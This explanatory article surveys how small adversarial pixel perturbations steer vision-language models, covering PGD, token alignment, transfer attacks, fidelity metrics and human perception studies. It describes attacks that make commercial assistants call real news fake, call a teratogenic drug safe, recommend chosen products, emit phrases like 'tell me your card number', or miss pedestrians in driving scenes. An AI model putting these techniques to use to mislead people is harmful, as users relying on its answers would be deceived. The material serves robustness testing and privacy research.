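# Steering how vision-language models interpret an image while keeping the image visually faithful

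## How a vision-language model reads an image and how the image can be changed to steer it

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and answers in text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, read documents, compare products and check whether a picture in the news is genuine. A model's interpretation of an image is whatever it reports about that image, including the objects in it, their attributes, the scene, the framing, or a choice such as stop or go.

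A vision-language model (VLM) interprets an image from its pixel values, and a small, calculated change to those values can drastically alter the interpretation. The model may then describe a cat where people see a dog. Steering means changing the model's interpretation in a chosen direction, here mainly by changing the image. Visual fidelity is how closely the altered image resembles the original. Steering is easy if fidelity doesn't matter, since pasting a cat over the dog would be enough, but it is difficult to do while preserving the image's appearance.

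The idea is older than VLMs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, credits two research groups with independently discovering in 2013 that an optimisation procedure could produce such images for simpler systems that only sort inputs into classes. These images became known as adversarial examples, and researchers still use the terms "attack" and "adversary" even when the person altering the photograph owns it.

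### From pixels to an answer

As an example, a user gives Qwen3-VL a photograph of a dog, 896 pixels wide and 512 high, and asks, "What is the main object in this image?" Anyone can download this model's weights. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), it has three modules: a vision encoder, a small connecting network called a merger, and a large language model.

The first step divides the image into a grid of 56 by 32 squares, called patches, each covering 16 by 16 pixels. The vision encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of 1,152 numbers. It also mixes information between patches, so the vector for a patch of ear also reflects the head around it. The merger then compresses each two-by-two block of vectors into one visual token, a vector of 4,096 numbers in the format the language model works with. This leaves 28 by 16, or 448, visual tokens. Zhang, Narayan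 and Sarkar (2026) give this arithmetic in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* and point out that each token's place in the sequence corresponds to a fixed block of the image, whatever the image shows. Two images of the same size therefore line up token by token, which some steering methods exploit.

The language model receives the visual tokens in one sequence with the words of the question and generates its answer one token at a time. Qwen3-VL also takes vectors from three intermediate levels of the encoder, converts each set with its own merger, and adds them to the first three layers of the language model. These three sets of vectors and the visual tokens are all the language model receives from the image. *PrivMark* (Xing, Akbari and colleagues, 2026) builds its method on this bottleneck, since pixels can influence the answer only through visual tokens. To get a different answer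 to the same question, a change to the image must therefore change the vectors it produces.

The vision encoder, which handles the pixels, is a small part of the model. It held between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in four open models examined in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026).

Most vision-language models still start from a pretrained encoder, as *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) notes. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) lists recent exceptions. Kimi K3's encoder is trained from scratch alongside the language model, and some designs, including a recent Gemma model, feed patches to the language model with almost no processing. In the encoder-free models that Chen and colleagues trained, the early layers of the language model took over the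 encoder's work. In such models, a steering method that targets an encoder's output would presumably have to target those layers instead.

### Images and captions in one space

Many vision encoders are trained with CLIP, a method that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They trained an image network and a text network together on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. Each network outputs an embedding, a vector that represents the whole image or the whole caption. Both kinds of vector have the same number of entries, so they can be compared directly using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

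Each training batch contains N image–caption pairs. There are N × N ways to pair an image with a caption in the batch, and only N of them are correct. Training adjusts both networks to make the true pairs more similar and the N² − N false pairs less similar. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each batch had over a billion possible pairings. The networks only have to match each caption to its image, not reproduce its wording. After training, a photograph of a dog is close to the phrase "a photo of a dog" in the shared space, and a photograph of a cat is farther away.

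This embedding space is convenient for steering because it turns "more like a cat" into a number that an optimiser can increase. The target can be a picture of a cat or a phrase. The training objective rewards correct pairings, but it has no term requiring two images that look the same to a person to get nearly the same embedding.

CLIP summarizes an image in a single vector, whereas a VLM usually passes hundreds of vectors for individual regions to its language model. An altered image can therefore match the target's CLIP embedding without matching the target region by region.

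### Steering as an optimisation problem

A digital photograph stores each pixel as three colour values, for red, green and blue, and each value is a whole number from 0 to 255. The dog photograph has about 1.38 million such values. The source image is the picture someone alters; the perturbation, written δ, is the difference between the altered image and the source. The budget, written ε, is the largest change allowed to any single value. With ε = 4/255 no value moves by more than four levels, or 1.6% of the full range. With ε = 1/255 each value can only drop one level, stay put or rise one level. Even that leaves three options for each of 1.38 million values, which is an enormous number of candidate images. (Some researchers write the budget as a plain fraction: the smallest one Zini and colleagues tried, 0.05, is about 13 levels.)

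The task is then:

minimise L(x + δ, t) over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

Here x is the source image, t is the target, and L is a loss, a number that falls as the model's interpretation approaches the target. The altered values must also stay within the valid range. One of the two 2013 groups posed the problem in reverse, fixing the interpretation and looking for the smallest perturbation that produces it.

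The usual solver is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) studied in detail. The gradient of the loss indicates whether raising or lowering each pixel value would help. PGD moves every value one small step in the helpful direction, clips back any value that has gone past the budget, and repeats. The model's weights never change. In one set-up of Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar, the step was half a level (0.5/255) and the limit was 500 steps, so a value could reach the edge of a 4/255 budget after eight steps. The rest of the run was used to find better combinations of values within the budget.

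The budget is a rough proxy for what people notice. Mądry and colleagues adopted it as a natural notion of similarity and left more comprehensive notions to future research.

### Aiming at the visual tokens or at the output text

What PGD achieves depends on the loss. One choice is to aim at the visual tokens. The maker of the perturbation picks a target image, the picture whose content the model should report instead, resizes it to match the source, and runs both through the encoder and merger. The loss compares them position by position:

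L = −(average over positions i of the cosine similarity between token i of the altered image and token i of the target image)

If the optimisation succeeds, the language model receives roughly the same input as it would from a cat photograph, and it should answer any question as if it had been shown one. Zini and colleagues use a closely related loss, the mean squared difference between encoder outputs. They compute gradients through the encoder alone, which saves a good deal of memory and time.

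The alternative is to target the output text by choosing a question and a desired answer, then adjusting the pixels until the model is likely to give that answer. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* gives an example in which PaliGemma 2 receives a picture of a red traffic light and is asked whether to stop or go. A language model gives every possible next word a score, and the loss here is the score of "stop" minus the score of "go". After 4 of 20 steps, "stop" still led by 13.1 to 11.8. After 8, "go" led by 13.3 to 9.1, and after all 20 it led by 13.7 to 5.6. The same procedure also got the model to answer "eject", a word the designers of a traffic system would not have planned for.

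Optimizing a perturbation toward a target text is direct, but it ties the perturbation to the question used to make it. The loss measures how likely the model is to say "cat" in reply to one prompt and has no term for removing the dog, so the model may well mention the dog again when the question is worded differently. Token alignment uses no prompt, but it requires a target image whose accurate description is the desired answer. Such an image may be hard to find for a framing or a value judgement.

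One approach in between, from Xing and colleagues, targets the language model's internal activations. They feed the model paired answers, one mentioning a person's age or race and one leaving such details out, and take the average difference between the resulting activations as a direction. They then optimise the photograph's pixels so that it shifts the activations in that direction.

All of this is targeted steering, which moves the model's interpretation toward a chosen target. An untargeted perturbation only moves the interpretation away from the source, which Zini and colleagues found far easier in their tests.

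### White-box access and transfer

PGD needs gradients, and computing them requires the model's weights. White-box access means that the maker of the perturbation can compute gradients through the same model that will read the image. NIST calls this a very strong assumption but says the main reason to study it is to test a system against the worst case. The assumption is quite realistic for models with downloadable weights.

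Outsiders can't access the weights of closed commercial models and can do little more than send images and read the answers. The common workaround, called transfer, is to make the perturbation on a surrogate model whose weights are available, then submit the resulting image to the closed model. NIST cites several studies suggesting that this can work because separately trained models learn partly overlapping boundaries between categories. For VLMs, the surrogate is often a public CLIP encoder, or several used together. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) steered current commercial models this way, using ordinary PGD and no new algorithm.

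Perturbation budgets from white-box and transfer settings are not comparable. A white-box budget measures only the perturbation needed for steering. A transferred perturbation must also work despite differences between the surrogate and the final model, and outside the laboratory it may have to survive the compression and resizing that websites apply to uploads. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar deliberately excluded both requirements to measure the perturbation needed for steering alone.

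### What the trade-off means

If the method and model stay fixed, raising the budget ε can only improve the best attainable loss or leave it unchanged, because every image within 4/255 of the source is also within 8/255 of it. In practice, stronger steering therefore tends to require more visible change. The success rate, which is the share of altered images that change the interpretation as intended, usually rises with ε too. It may not rise smoothly, because PGD can miss the best perturbation and a lower loss does not guarantee a different answer. A larger budget brought no improvement for one of the four models that Zini and colleagues steered towards targets.

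Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar found that token alignment kept improving as the perturbation budget grew, while text-based steering levelled off at 4/255. The trade-off between steering and visible change therefore depends on the method as well as the model, and a better method can steer more with less visible change. Failure at a small budget is also weak evidence of robustness, because the success rate alone doesn't show whether the model is hard to steer or the method is poor.

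### Who has a stake

An altered image can harm people who trust a model's answers, without any sign that something is wrong. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues altered images so that commercial assistants called a real news event fake, said a drug that causes birth defects was safe in pregnancy, or recommended a watch the researchers had chosen from three. They count an attack as successful only if the response changes and the exchange still looks normal to the reader. A visibly corrupted photograph would give the reader a reason to doubt the answer.

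Owners of photographs can use the same technique to protect privacy. A model asked only to describe a picture can give a stranger's apparent age, gender and race. Xing and colleagues try to prevent this with a perturbation that the owner adds once, before publishing. The perturbation must then work on models and questions that nobody can foresee. *VIP* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) hides a single region from the model and keeps the rest readable. Blurring the region would also hide it from the friends who are meant to see it. *Imperceptible and Reversible Adversarial Examples against Vision-Language Models for Privacy Protection* (2026) adds a way to recover a close copy of the original.

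Testers need to know what a model's interpretation of an image depends on before anyone relies on it for driver assistance, content moderation or medical images. To test this, they need altered images that still look the same to people. If an altered photo still looks like the same dog to everyone but the model identifies it as a cat, the model's answer depended on patterns that people do not use. Repainting the dog as a cat would show nothing about robustness, because "cat" would then be the correct answer.

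## What counts as visual fidelity

Visual fidelity has two parts. Faithfulness is how closely the altered image matches the source image, and naturalness is how much the altered image looks like an ordinary photograph. A viewer needs the source image to judge faithfulness but not naturalness.

If faint noise changes each pixel value in the dog photograph by at most two levels, the result is faithful. It is also natural, unless the noise shows on a smooth patch such as the sky. If someone instead replaces the dog with a cat and gets the light and shadows right, the new picture is highly natural, because a viewer who sees only that picture has no reason to doubt it. But it is unfaithful, because the subject of the photograph is gone.

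It is harder to judge whether a relit photograph is faithful. The same dog in the same pose at dusk instead of noon has the same outline and fur, but nearly every pixel value has changed, many by fifty levels or more. A tester checking whether the model still recognises the dog would probably call this faithful, but a furniture shop that has to show a sofa's exact colour would not accept the same change. The review *Quantifying Visual Image Quality* (2021) describes one way to draw the line, which counts shifts in brightness and contrast as nonstructural because they leave the structure of objects alone, and all other distortions as structural. A visible change also does not always damage a picture, since people can notice boosted contrast at once without finding the picture any worse.

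Actual methods produce mixed cases too. In *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), 346 people gave over 34,000 ratings, half of them to real photographs and half to the output of six methods for fooling an image classifier (a model that only sorts images into classes). One of the six, ACA, makes entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the source, yet people rated them as more real than the output of three of the other methods. *SCOOTER* measures naturalness against the collection the source came from, so an altered image can pass as natural even if it is as small, old and badly lit as the other photographs in that collection.

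### Shape and texture

Shape is the contours and layout of objects. Texture is the fine local pattern of their surfaces, such as fur, bark or brickwork. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) shows a well-known image that combines the shape of a cat with the texture of elephant skin.

Steering usually does less dramatic damage to texture. Pixel perturbations tend to leave a grainy or wavy pattern on surfaces without moving the contours. *VEAttack* (2025) reports conspicuous distortion of this sort in images from M-Attack, a method for steering VLMs through surrogate models. Steering can also remove texture. Fazlija and colleagues found that DiffAttack, which works inside a diffusion model (a kind of image generator), often left surfaces unrealistically smooth.

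A method can distort shape while preserving texture by moving pixels instead of changing their colours. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023) uses a warping technique called stAdv, which gives every pixel a small displacement and penalises neighbours that move differently. Nearby pixels therefore move together, so surfaces keep their texture while outlines bend. Small warps are hard to spot. In a test of another warping method, *SSTA* (2023), more than twenty people compared altered images with the originals side by side. They could zoom in and had 100 seconds per image, and about 89% of their annotations for that method were "unchanged".

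Colour needs to be considered separately from shape and texture. One recolouring method in the SCOOTER study gave a green lizard prominent red patches, which people notice immediately even if every contour and scale is unchanged.

### What the budget leaves out

The budget ε caps only the largest change, so it does not limit how many values change or where. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) points out that an image with one pixel off by 100 levels has the same ε as an image with every pixel off by 100 levels.

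In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) measured how the size and position of a perturbation affect whether people notice it. Their 42 participants pressed an arrow key to strengthen a perturbation and stopped when the picture looked just noticeably different from the original. On a photograph of a cat, a block of 8 by 12 pixels in the centre became noticeable at a median change of 35 levels, and a block of 101 by 101 pixels at 12. When the perturbation changed 288 red values scattered at random, people needed 62 levels to notice, but they needed only 37 when it changed the same number of red values around the cat's eyes.

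The comparison between the scattered dots and the eyes rules out p-norms as measures of visual fidelity. A p-norm raises the size of every change to the power p, adds up the results and takes the p-th root. The limiting case is ε, which counts only the largest change. Two perturbations that change the same number of values by the same amount have the same p-norm for every p, so if people notice one much earlier than the other, no p-norm can capture the difference.

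Changing more of an image doesn't always make the change easier to see. On a photograph of a panda, people noticed a change to the large central block at 6 levels, but they didn't notice a change to the whole picture until it reached 9.5 levels. The researchers suspect that the edge of the block stood out against the black and white fur.

The same thing happens with realistic perturbations. *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021) tested several methods at ε = 16/255, and people's accuracy at telling altered faces from untouched ones ranged from 55% to 95% depending on the method. The average change was 4.4 for the method people noticed least and 11.6 for the one they noticed most.

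*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports a human study for VLMs. Ten people each saw 40 images from four steering methods, all at ε = 16/255, and picked the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from AnyAttack, 54% of those from SSA-CWA, and about 30% of those from each of M-Attack and its successor. Since all 40 images were perturbed and everyone had to pick half, these figures rank the methods but don't measure how often a person would notice the perturbations.

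Researchers also define ε in different ways. In *Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), it is the average budget per pixel, and the method moves most of that budget onto the objects that a caption mentions. Pixels on those objects can then change by more than ε, whereas an ordinary budget limits every pixel to ε.

### PSNR

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) takes all the changes into account instead of only the largest. It squares the change to each pixel value, averages the squares to get the mean squared error (MSE), and compares that with the largest possible value:

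PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

The unit is the decibel (dB), and higher means closer to the source. If every value is off by exactly k levels, the MSE is k² and the formula becomes 20 · log₁₀(255/k):

| Every value off by | PSNR |
|---|---|
| 1 level | 48 dB |
| 2 levels | 42 dB |
| 4 levels | 36 dB |
| 8 levels | 30 dB |
| 16 levels | 24 dB |

Each doubling of the change lowers PSNR by about 6 dB. These figures are also the lowest PSNR possible within each budget. For example, the worst case at ε = 16/255 is a perturbation that moves every value by 16.

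That gives a quick check on reported budgets. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) presents a method (LTA) that alters the compressed code from which an image generator's decoder rebuilds a picture. The paper sets ε to 16/255, but its images average 22.3 dB in the main test, below the 24 dB floor for that budget, so some values must have moved by more than 16 levels. This can happen because the method penalises changes beyond the budget but does not clip them. Encoding and rebuilding a picture without steering already brought PSNR down to 26 dB.

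PSNR doesn't account for where the changes are or what pattern they form. Brightening a whole photograph by 8 levels gives 30 dB, and so does random speckle of 8 levels up or down, although the speckle is far more likely to look like damage. For Sen and colleagues' cat, the formula gives about 47 dB for the small block and 36 dB for the large one, an 11 dB difference, although both are set to the point where people just notice them. A relit photograph scores lowest. A shift of 50 levels everywhere gives 14 dB, even if the dog is perfectly recognisable.

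### Does a high SSIM mean that nobody can see the change?

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images, usually after converting them to greyscale. For a window x in the source and the matching window y in the altered image:

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂))

Here μ is the average brightness in the window, σ² is the variance (how much brightness varies), and σₓᵧ is the covariance (how much the two windows get brighter and darker in the same places). C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The standard version uses 11-by-11-pixel windows and averages their scores over the image. Identical images score 1.

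An SSIM score of 0.99 does not prove that a change is invisible, though many people treat it as proof. *Understanding SSIM* (2020) shows pairs of plain colour patches that score about 0.99 but are clearly different colours. Converting images to greyscale before computing SSIM can turn very different colours into the same grey, so the score does not reflect the colour difference.

The formula has other gaps, even for greyscale images. A plain white patch (255) and a light grey one (225) score 0.992 despite differing by 30 levels. Averaging also hides local changes. If someone swaps an object that fills 2% of the picture, and the windows there score 0 while all the others score 1, the image still gets 0.98.

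A low SSIM score also doesn't prove that damage is visible. Black (0) and almost black (2) look the same on most screens but score only 0.62, because the formula exaggerates differences between dark values. *Understanding SSIM* also compares two greyscale photographs with opposite checkerboard patterns of plus and minus 6 levels. They look alike unless the viewer zooms in far, yet many of their pixels have negative scores. For a scene under two different lightings, the map of SSIM scores shows an error at a nearly invisible spot under a statue but none where the background has changed in brightness.

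Studies disagree on whether SSIM is better than a p-norm. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) tested people and concluded that quality measures of SSIM's general type are a solid substitute for p-norms. Sen and colleagues found that a p-norm with p = 3 matched their participants' judgments better than SSIM did, though no measure matched them well. Eight of their ten perturbations were artificial blocks and dots, which may explain some of the disagreement.

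### Why a neural metric can be fooled

Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) runs two images through a neural network trained to recognise objects and compares the network's internal activations at several layers. It combines the differences into one score, using weights fitted to people's choices about which of two distorted versions of an image was closer to the original. A lower score means the images are more similar.

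LPIPS works well on ordinary distortions. Ghildyal and Liu tested it on 12,227 of these three-image comparisons in which everyone had made the same choice. LPIPS matched that choice in 92% of them, and SSIM matched it in 81%.

They then used PGD to alter the version that people preferred, by less than four levels per value, so that the metric would score the other version better. This reversed 78% of the correct rankings by LPIPS, 54% of those by SSIM, and 21% of those by DISTS, a neural metric designed to account for both structure and texture. Changing a single pixel in these 64-by-64 images reversed 82% of the correct LPIPS rankings, but only 18% of the correct SSIM rankings.

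This happens for the same reason that steering is possible. A neural metric computes a number from pixels through a differentiable network, so an optimiser can push that number up or down just as it can push an embedding towards "cat". Fitting the metric to human judgements of blur or compression does little to constrain its output on perturbations found by an optimiser. *R-LPIPS* (2023) describes a metric as inheriting both the useful features of its underlying network and that network's sensitivity to adversarial perturbations.

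Larger networks have not fixed the problem. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) tested DreamSim, a metric that combines three large vision encoders, in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*. DreamSim agreed with people on 96.2% of comparisons, but on only 0.5% after the reference image was perturbed by at most 4/255. Adversarially trained CLIP encoders were much more robust.

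For steering, the error can go in either direction. A method that includes LPIPS in its loss may produce images that score well but are visibly damaged. A perturbation that nobody minds can also score badly, because it was made to disturb the kind of features that the metric compares. Sen and colleagues measured distances inside the network that their adversarial noise was made to fool. On a photograph of a macaw, barely noticeable adversarial noise had a median distance of 13.6, compared with 1.8 for equally noticeable scattered dots.

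### Scores that do not use the source

BRISQUE (Blind/Referenceless Image Spatial Quality Evaluator) scores an altered image without comparing it to the original. It adjusts each pixel's brightness for the average and spread of the surrounding pixels, then calculates a score from the statistics of the adjusted values. The scoring formula is fitted to people's ratings of blurred, noisy and compressed photographs, and a lower score means better quality. A related measure, NIQE, compares such statistics with those of undistorted photographs and needs no human ratings.

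Both can detect noise or smearing, but they cannot measure faithfulness to the original image. A clean photograph of a cat can get an excellent score even if the original shows a dog.

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) uses a neural network's features to compare a whole set of altered images with a set of real ones, so it cannot score a single image. Fazlija and colleagues computed a close relative of FID with a newer network, and the recolouring method NCF scored best by a wide margin, though people found its images the least convincing. The combined ranking of the six methods on eight automatic measures was almost the reverse of the human ranking. TOPIQ, the measure closest to people's ratings, rarely exceeded a correlation of 0.3 with them on individual images.

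Given such conflicts, *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine measures side by side. This is more informative than a single score, although all nine can still miss the same distortion.

Another option is to ask a VLM. Fazlija and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how real each image looked, using the same scale as human raters. It rated 96% of real photographs as real and flagged roughly 90% or more of the images from four methods, but only 61% and 29% for the two methods that were hardest to detect. This is useful for a first pass because rating almost 3,000 images costs about $5, compared with £215 for a study with people. Newer models may do better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. But a VLM's ratings may be less reliable for images made to steer VLMs, since the perturbation may change the rating too.

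### What people notice

Tests with people are the most direct evidence, but the result depends on what participants see. Showing them the source next to the altered image tests faithfulness. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers looked at pairs of face photographs and said which one was perturbed or that the two were the same. At a perturbation level of 4/255, they could not tell the images apart, according to the paper's statistical test.

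Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none, especially in a small study. Fazlija and colleagues therefore set a margin of 0.2 points beforehand, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). A method passes only if the ratings rule out a larger gap between its images and real photographs. None of the six methods passed, and the closest averaged −0.52, against 0.59 for the real photographs in the same experiment. Because the classifier in this study was adversarially trained, fooling it took larger changes, and the same methods might score better against an ordinary classifier.

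Shaar and colleagues ran a smaller test of naturalness. Eight participants saw one image at a time, without its source, and said whether it was original or modified. The set contained 50 clean images and 50 from each of four methods. The PSNR and SSIM columns below show averages for images made using one of the paper's three surrogate models.

| Images | Judged original | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
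| Clean | 91.5% | – | – |
| DiffAttack | 57.0% | 23.3 dB | 0.757 |
| GI-FGSM | 19.2% | 25.9 dB | 0.718 |
| LTA | 19.0% | 22.3 dB | 0.742 |
| P2FA | 11.5% | 26.9 dB | 0.765 |

P2FA has the best PSNR and SSIM of the four methods, but participants rejected its images most often. LPIPS and FID rank DiffAttack first, as participants did. PSNR disagrees with the participants partly because it measures closeness to a source image they never saw, so a DiffAttack image could differ greatly from the original photograph and still look like a photograph. Even so, participants rejected 43% of DiffAttack's images and fewer than 9% of the clean ones.

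These figures are rough because the study had only eight participants, and Shaar and colleagues present them only as an indication. The images were all made to attack image classifiers, so the percentages don't carry over to VLMs. The closest figures for VLMs come from a second test in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, in which people tried to tell 25 clean images from 25 altered by M-Attack's successor. They recognised 42% of the altered images at ε = 16/255 and 27% at 8/255. At 8/255 they also mislabelled more of the clean images, which suggests some of their correct answers were guesses.

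## What counts as a changed interpretation, and how small a pixel change can produce it

How much an image has to change depends on what counts as a changed interpretation, and researchers use very different tests. Some count any answer that differs from the original, while others require the model to name a chosen object and also say that the original object is absent. A pixel-change budget is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test was used.

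The table below orders the kinds of change by how demanding they are. The source image is a photograph of a dog on a lawn.

| Change | Possible answer | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupted answer | "A collage of coloured fragments" | Anything except the original description |
| Changed attribute | "An injured dog on a lawn" | One new property, with everything else kept |
| Target object added | "A dog and a cat on a lawn" | One new object, with everything else kept |
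| Source object replaced | "A cat on a lawn" | The new object present and the old one absent |
| Whole scene replaced | "A cat on a sofa" | Nothing left of the source |

Difficulty doesn't necessarily rise in exactly this order. Adding a cat without disturbing anything else may well be harder than replacing the dog and ignoring what happens to the lawn. Changes of tone or viewpoint, which leave every object in place, need separate tests.

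### Disrupting an answer is not installing one

Far more descriptions of a photograph are inaccurate than accurate, so a perturbation can disrupt a model's answer by pushing the visual tokens far enough from their original values in any direction. Installing a chosen answer is harder because the perturbation has to bring the tokens close to one particular set of values.

Zini and colleagues tested both disruption and steering on the same 1,000 source images with nearly the same algorithm. For disruption, they reversed the sign of the loss, so the optimiser increased the distance between the encoder outputs for the altered image and the source. They started from a copy of the source with slight random noise, because the gradient of a squared distance is zero when the two images are identical. At a budget of about 13 levels, disruption succeeded on 93% to 99.8% of images, depending on the model.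 Steering towards a randomly chosen second image succeeded on 41% with Granite-Vision, 26% with FastVLM, 9% with Qwen2.5-VL and 2% with Phi-3.5-Vision, which therefore looks very fragile or very robust depending on which of the two a tester measures.

Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, measured disruption and installation on the same answers. They built their altered pictures in two steps:

1. They chose seven target phrases, such as "visit www.example.com" and "tell me your card number". For each phrase they optimised an abstract image so that a group of open VLMs would answer with the phrase, whatever the question. Each of the 2,000 optimisation steps used one question drawn at random from a pool of 60. They repeated this with groups of two, three and four models, which gave 21 abstract images.
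2. A pretrained network from the steering method AnyAttack turned each abstract image into noise of at most 16/255. They added this noise to seven ordinary pictures: three photographs and four screenshots or scans. The 147 results had a PSNR of about 25.2 dB, close to the 24 dB floor for that budget.

They then asked the models in each group 15 everyday questions about each altered picture and its original. This gave 6,615 pairs of answers.

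| What happened to the answer | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Clearly different wording, by automatic text comparison | 66.4% |
| Substantial or complete change, according to a judge model | 46.6% |
| Any content related to the target phrase | 0.756% (50 pairs) |
| The phrase or a close variant | 0.287% (19 pairs) |
| The phrase itself | 0.030% (2 pairs) |

The text comparison counts rewording alone as a change. Qwen2-VL-2B's wording changed every time, but the judge found a substantial change in only 56% of its answers. The count of 50 also includes weak matches, such as the word "PRESIDENT" when the target phrase was about a rigged election. Even so, changed answers outnumber answers with any trace of the target by about 88 to 1 in the text comparison and 62 to 1 in the judge's ratings.

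BLIP-2 lowers all these rates because it supplied a third of the pairs and none of its answers changed. For the other three models, the wording changed in more than 99% of pairs, and about 1.1% contained some trace of the target. BLIP-2 compresses each image into 32 vectors before the language model receives it, and Liu and Lao suggest that this may filter out the noise. They list other possible causes, including AnyAttack's network, but did not run the experiment that would separate them. Other perturbations do affect BLIP-2. In *ADVEDM* (2025), perturbations computed through BLIP-2's own encoder, at half the budget, removed a chosen object from its descriptions in 74% of cases.

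The pipeline is probably also a big reason the installation rate is low. Liu and Lao never optimise the final picture against the model that answers, and AnyAttack's network loses much of the phrase. For example, some answers said "account number" when the target was "card number". In *Attention Hijacking*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) optimised each picture directly, also at 16/255, and counted a success only if the answer matched the target sentence character for character. With ordinary PGD, InternVL-2.5 gave the exact sentence in 92.8% of tests.

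That figure holds only for the question used in the optimisation. It fell to 34.1% when Wang and colleagues reworded the question and to 3.5% when they asked something unrelated to the picture. They attributed this to attention, the weights that a language model gives to earlier tokens when it generates a word. In successful cases the visual tokens got more weight than the words of the question, but this did not hold when a new question made the steering fail. They therefore added a penalty to the loss whenever the average weight per visual token was less than 1.5 times the average per text token. Success on InternVL-2.5 then rose to 97.1% for reworded questions and 95.7% for unrelated ones. But a model that gives the same sentence in reply to every question is no longer answering questions about the picture, so this shows control over the output more than a changed interpretation.

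### Strict and lenient tests

Tests of targeted steering also vary in strictness. Zini and colleagues ask the VLM for a one-sentence description, then use a small language model to check whether it has the same main idea as the description of the target image. This test is lenient because "A cat sitting beside a dog" might pass as a match for a photograph of a cat, and they don't ask the VLM whether the dog is still there.

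Keyword tests can apply a stricter or looser standard for what counts as a changed interpretation. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) counts how many of the target image's keywords appear in the model's description and sets three thresholds, the strictest of which requires all of them. On each of the six models compared, every method scored lower as the test became stricter.

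An answer can contain all the required keywords and still reject the target. *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) therefore also uses a list of words and phrases that must not appear. In one scenario, the altered image is meant to make the model recommend GameStop shares. The answer must contain "GameStop", but it fails if it also names Nvidia, Apple or another rival, or includes a phrase such as "not buy GameStop". A separate check tests that the model doesn't mention GameStop when answering other questions in the conversation.

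### Changing one thing and keeping the rest

When the aim is to change only one attribute or object, the test must also check what stayed the same. *ADVEDM* does this for methods that remove or add a single object at ε = 8/255. To remove an object, the method compares each image patch's embedding with that of the object's name and selects the patches that match. It then pushes their embeddings towards those of blank patches, while a second loss term keeps the other patches near their original values. To add an object, it selects patches in an empty area of the background and moves them towards a generated picture of the object.

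Across 1,000 images and five models, removal succeeded in 76.8% of cases, and the descriptions kept 66.7% of the other objects. Addition succeeded in 70.2% of cases and kept 71.6%. Three older attacks succeeded in 74% to 85% of cases but kept only 11% to 19% of the other objects.

This matters when another system acts on the model's answer. In driving scenes, *ADVEDM* counts an attack as successful only if the model returns a valid decision that fits the false perception, such as driving on because a pedestrian seems to be absent. The older attacks succeeded in 14% to 20% of cases, because a model that can no longer make sense of the whole road scene tends to return an error. The two new methods succeeded in 72% to 81%.

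Hiding an object from a model can also make the model mention one that isn't there. Guesmi and Shafique (2026), in *Do Not Leave a Gap*, attribute this to methods that suppress the features of a region, which leaves a gap that the language model fills with something plausible. They therefore measure separately whether the hidden object is gone from the description, what share of the other objects remains, and whether an object detector can find each newly mentioned object in the image. Their own method makes the hidden region's features resemble the background instead of suppressing them. It kept up to 86% of the other objects and reduced invented ones by up to a factor of three.

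Changing one attribute should likewise not affect the answers to unrelated questions. *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* (2025) shows images for which GPT-4 answered incorrectly about one attribute but correctly on an unrelated question. These are selected examples, so they prove that the effect is possible but not that it is common.

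Changing what an object is seems to take a larger pixel change than altering one of its attributes. The evidence comes from de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoder-as-a-Probe*. They ask a VLM a question, such as whether a piece of clothing is damaged, and calculate how small changes in the visual tokens affect the scores of the possible answers. This gives them a direction, for example from "intact" towards "damaged", and they optimise the pixels to move the encoder's output along it. The optimisation passes gradients only through the encoder and doesn't use any particular wording of the question.

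They demonstrated this on two pictures, using the small open model Ministral 3 3B. In the first, a change invisible to people made a dress for sale look damaged to the model. Asked whether a barely worn dress was worth $30, the model warned of visible wear and tear. In the second, they wanted a poisonous fly agaric to pass for an edible mushroom, which required raising the limit on the change to each pixel to 8/255. The larger model Ministral 3 14B then described young morels, but the noise was visible in the blurry areas of the photograph, where no natural texture hid it.

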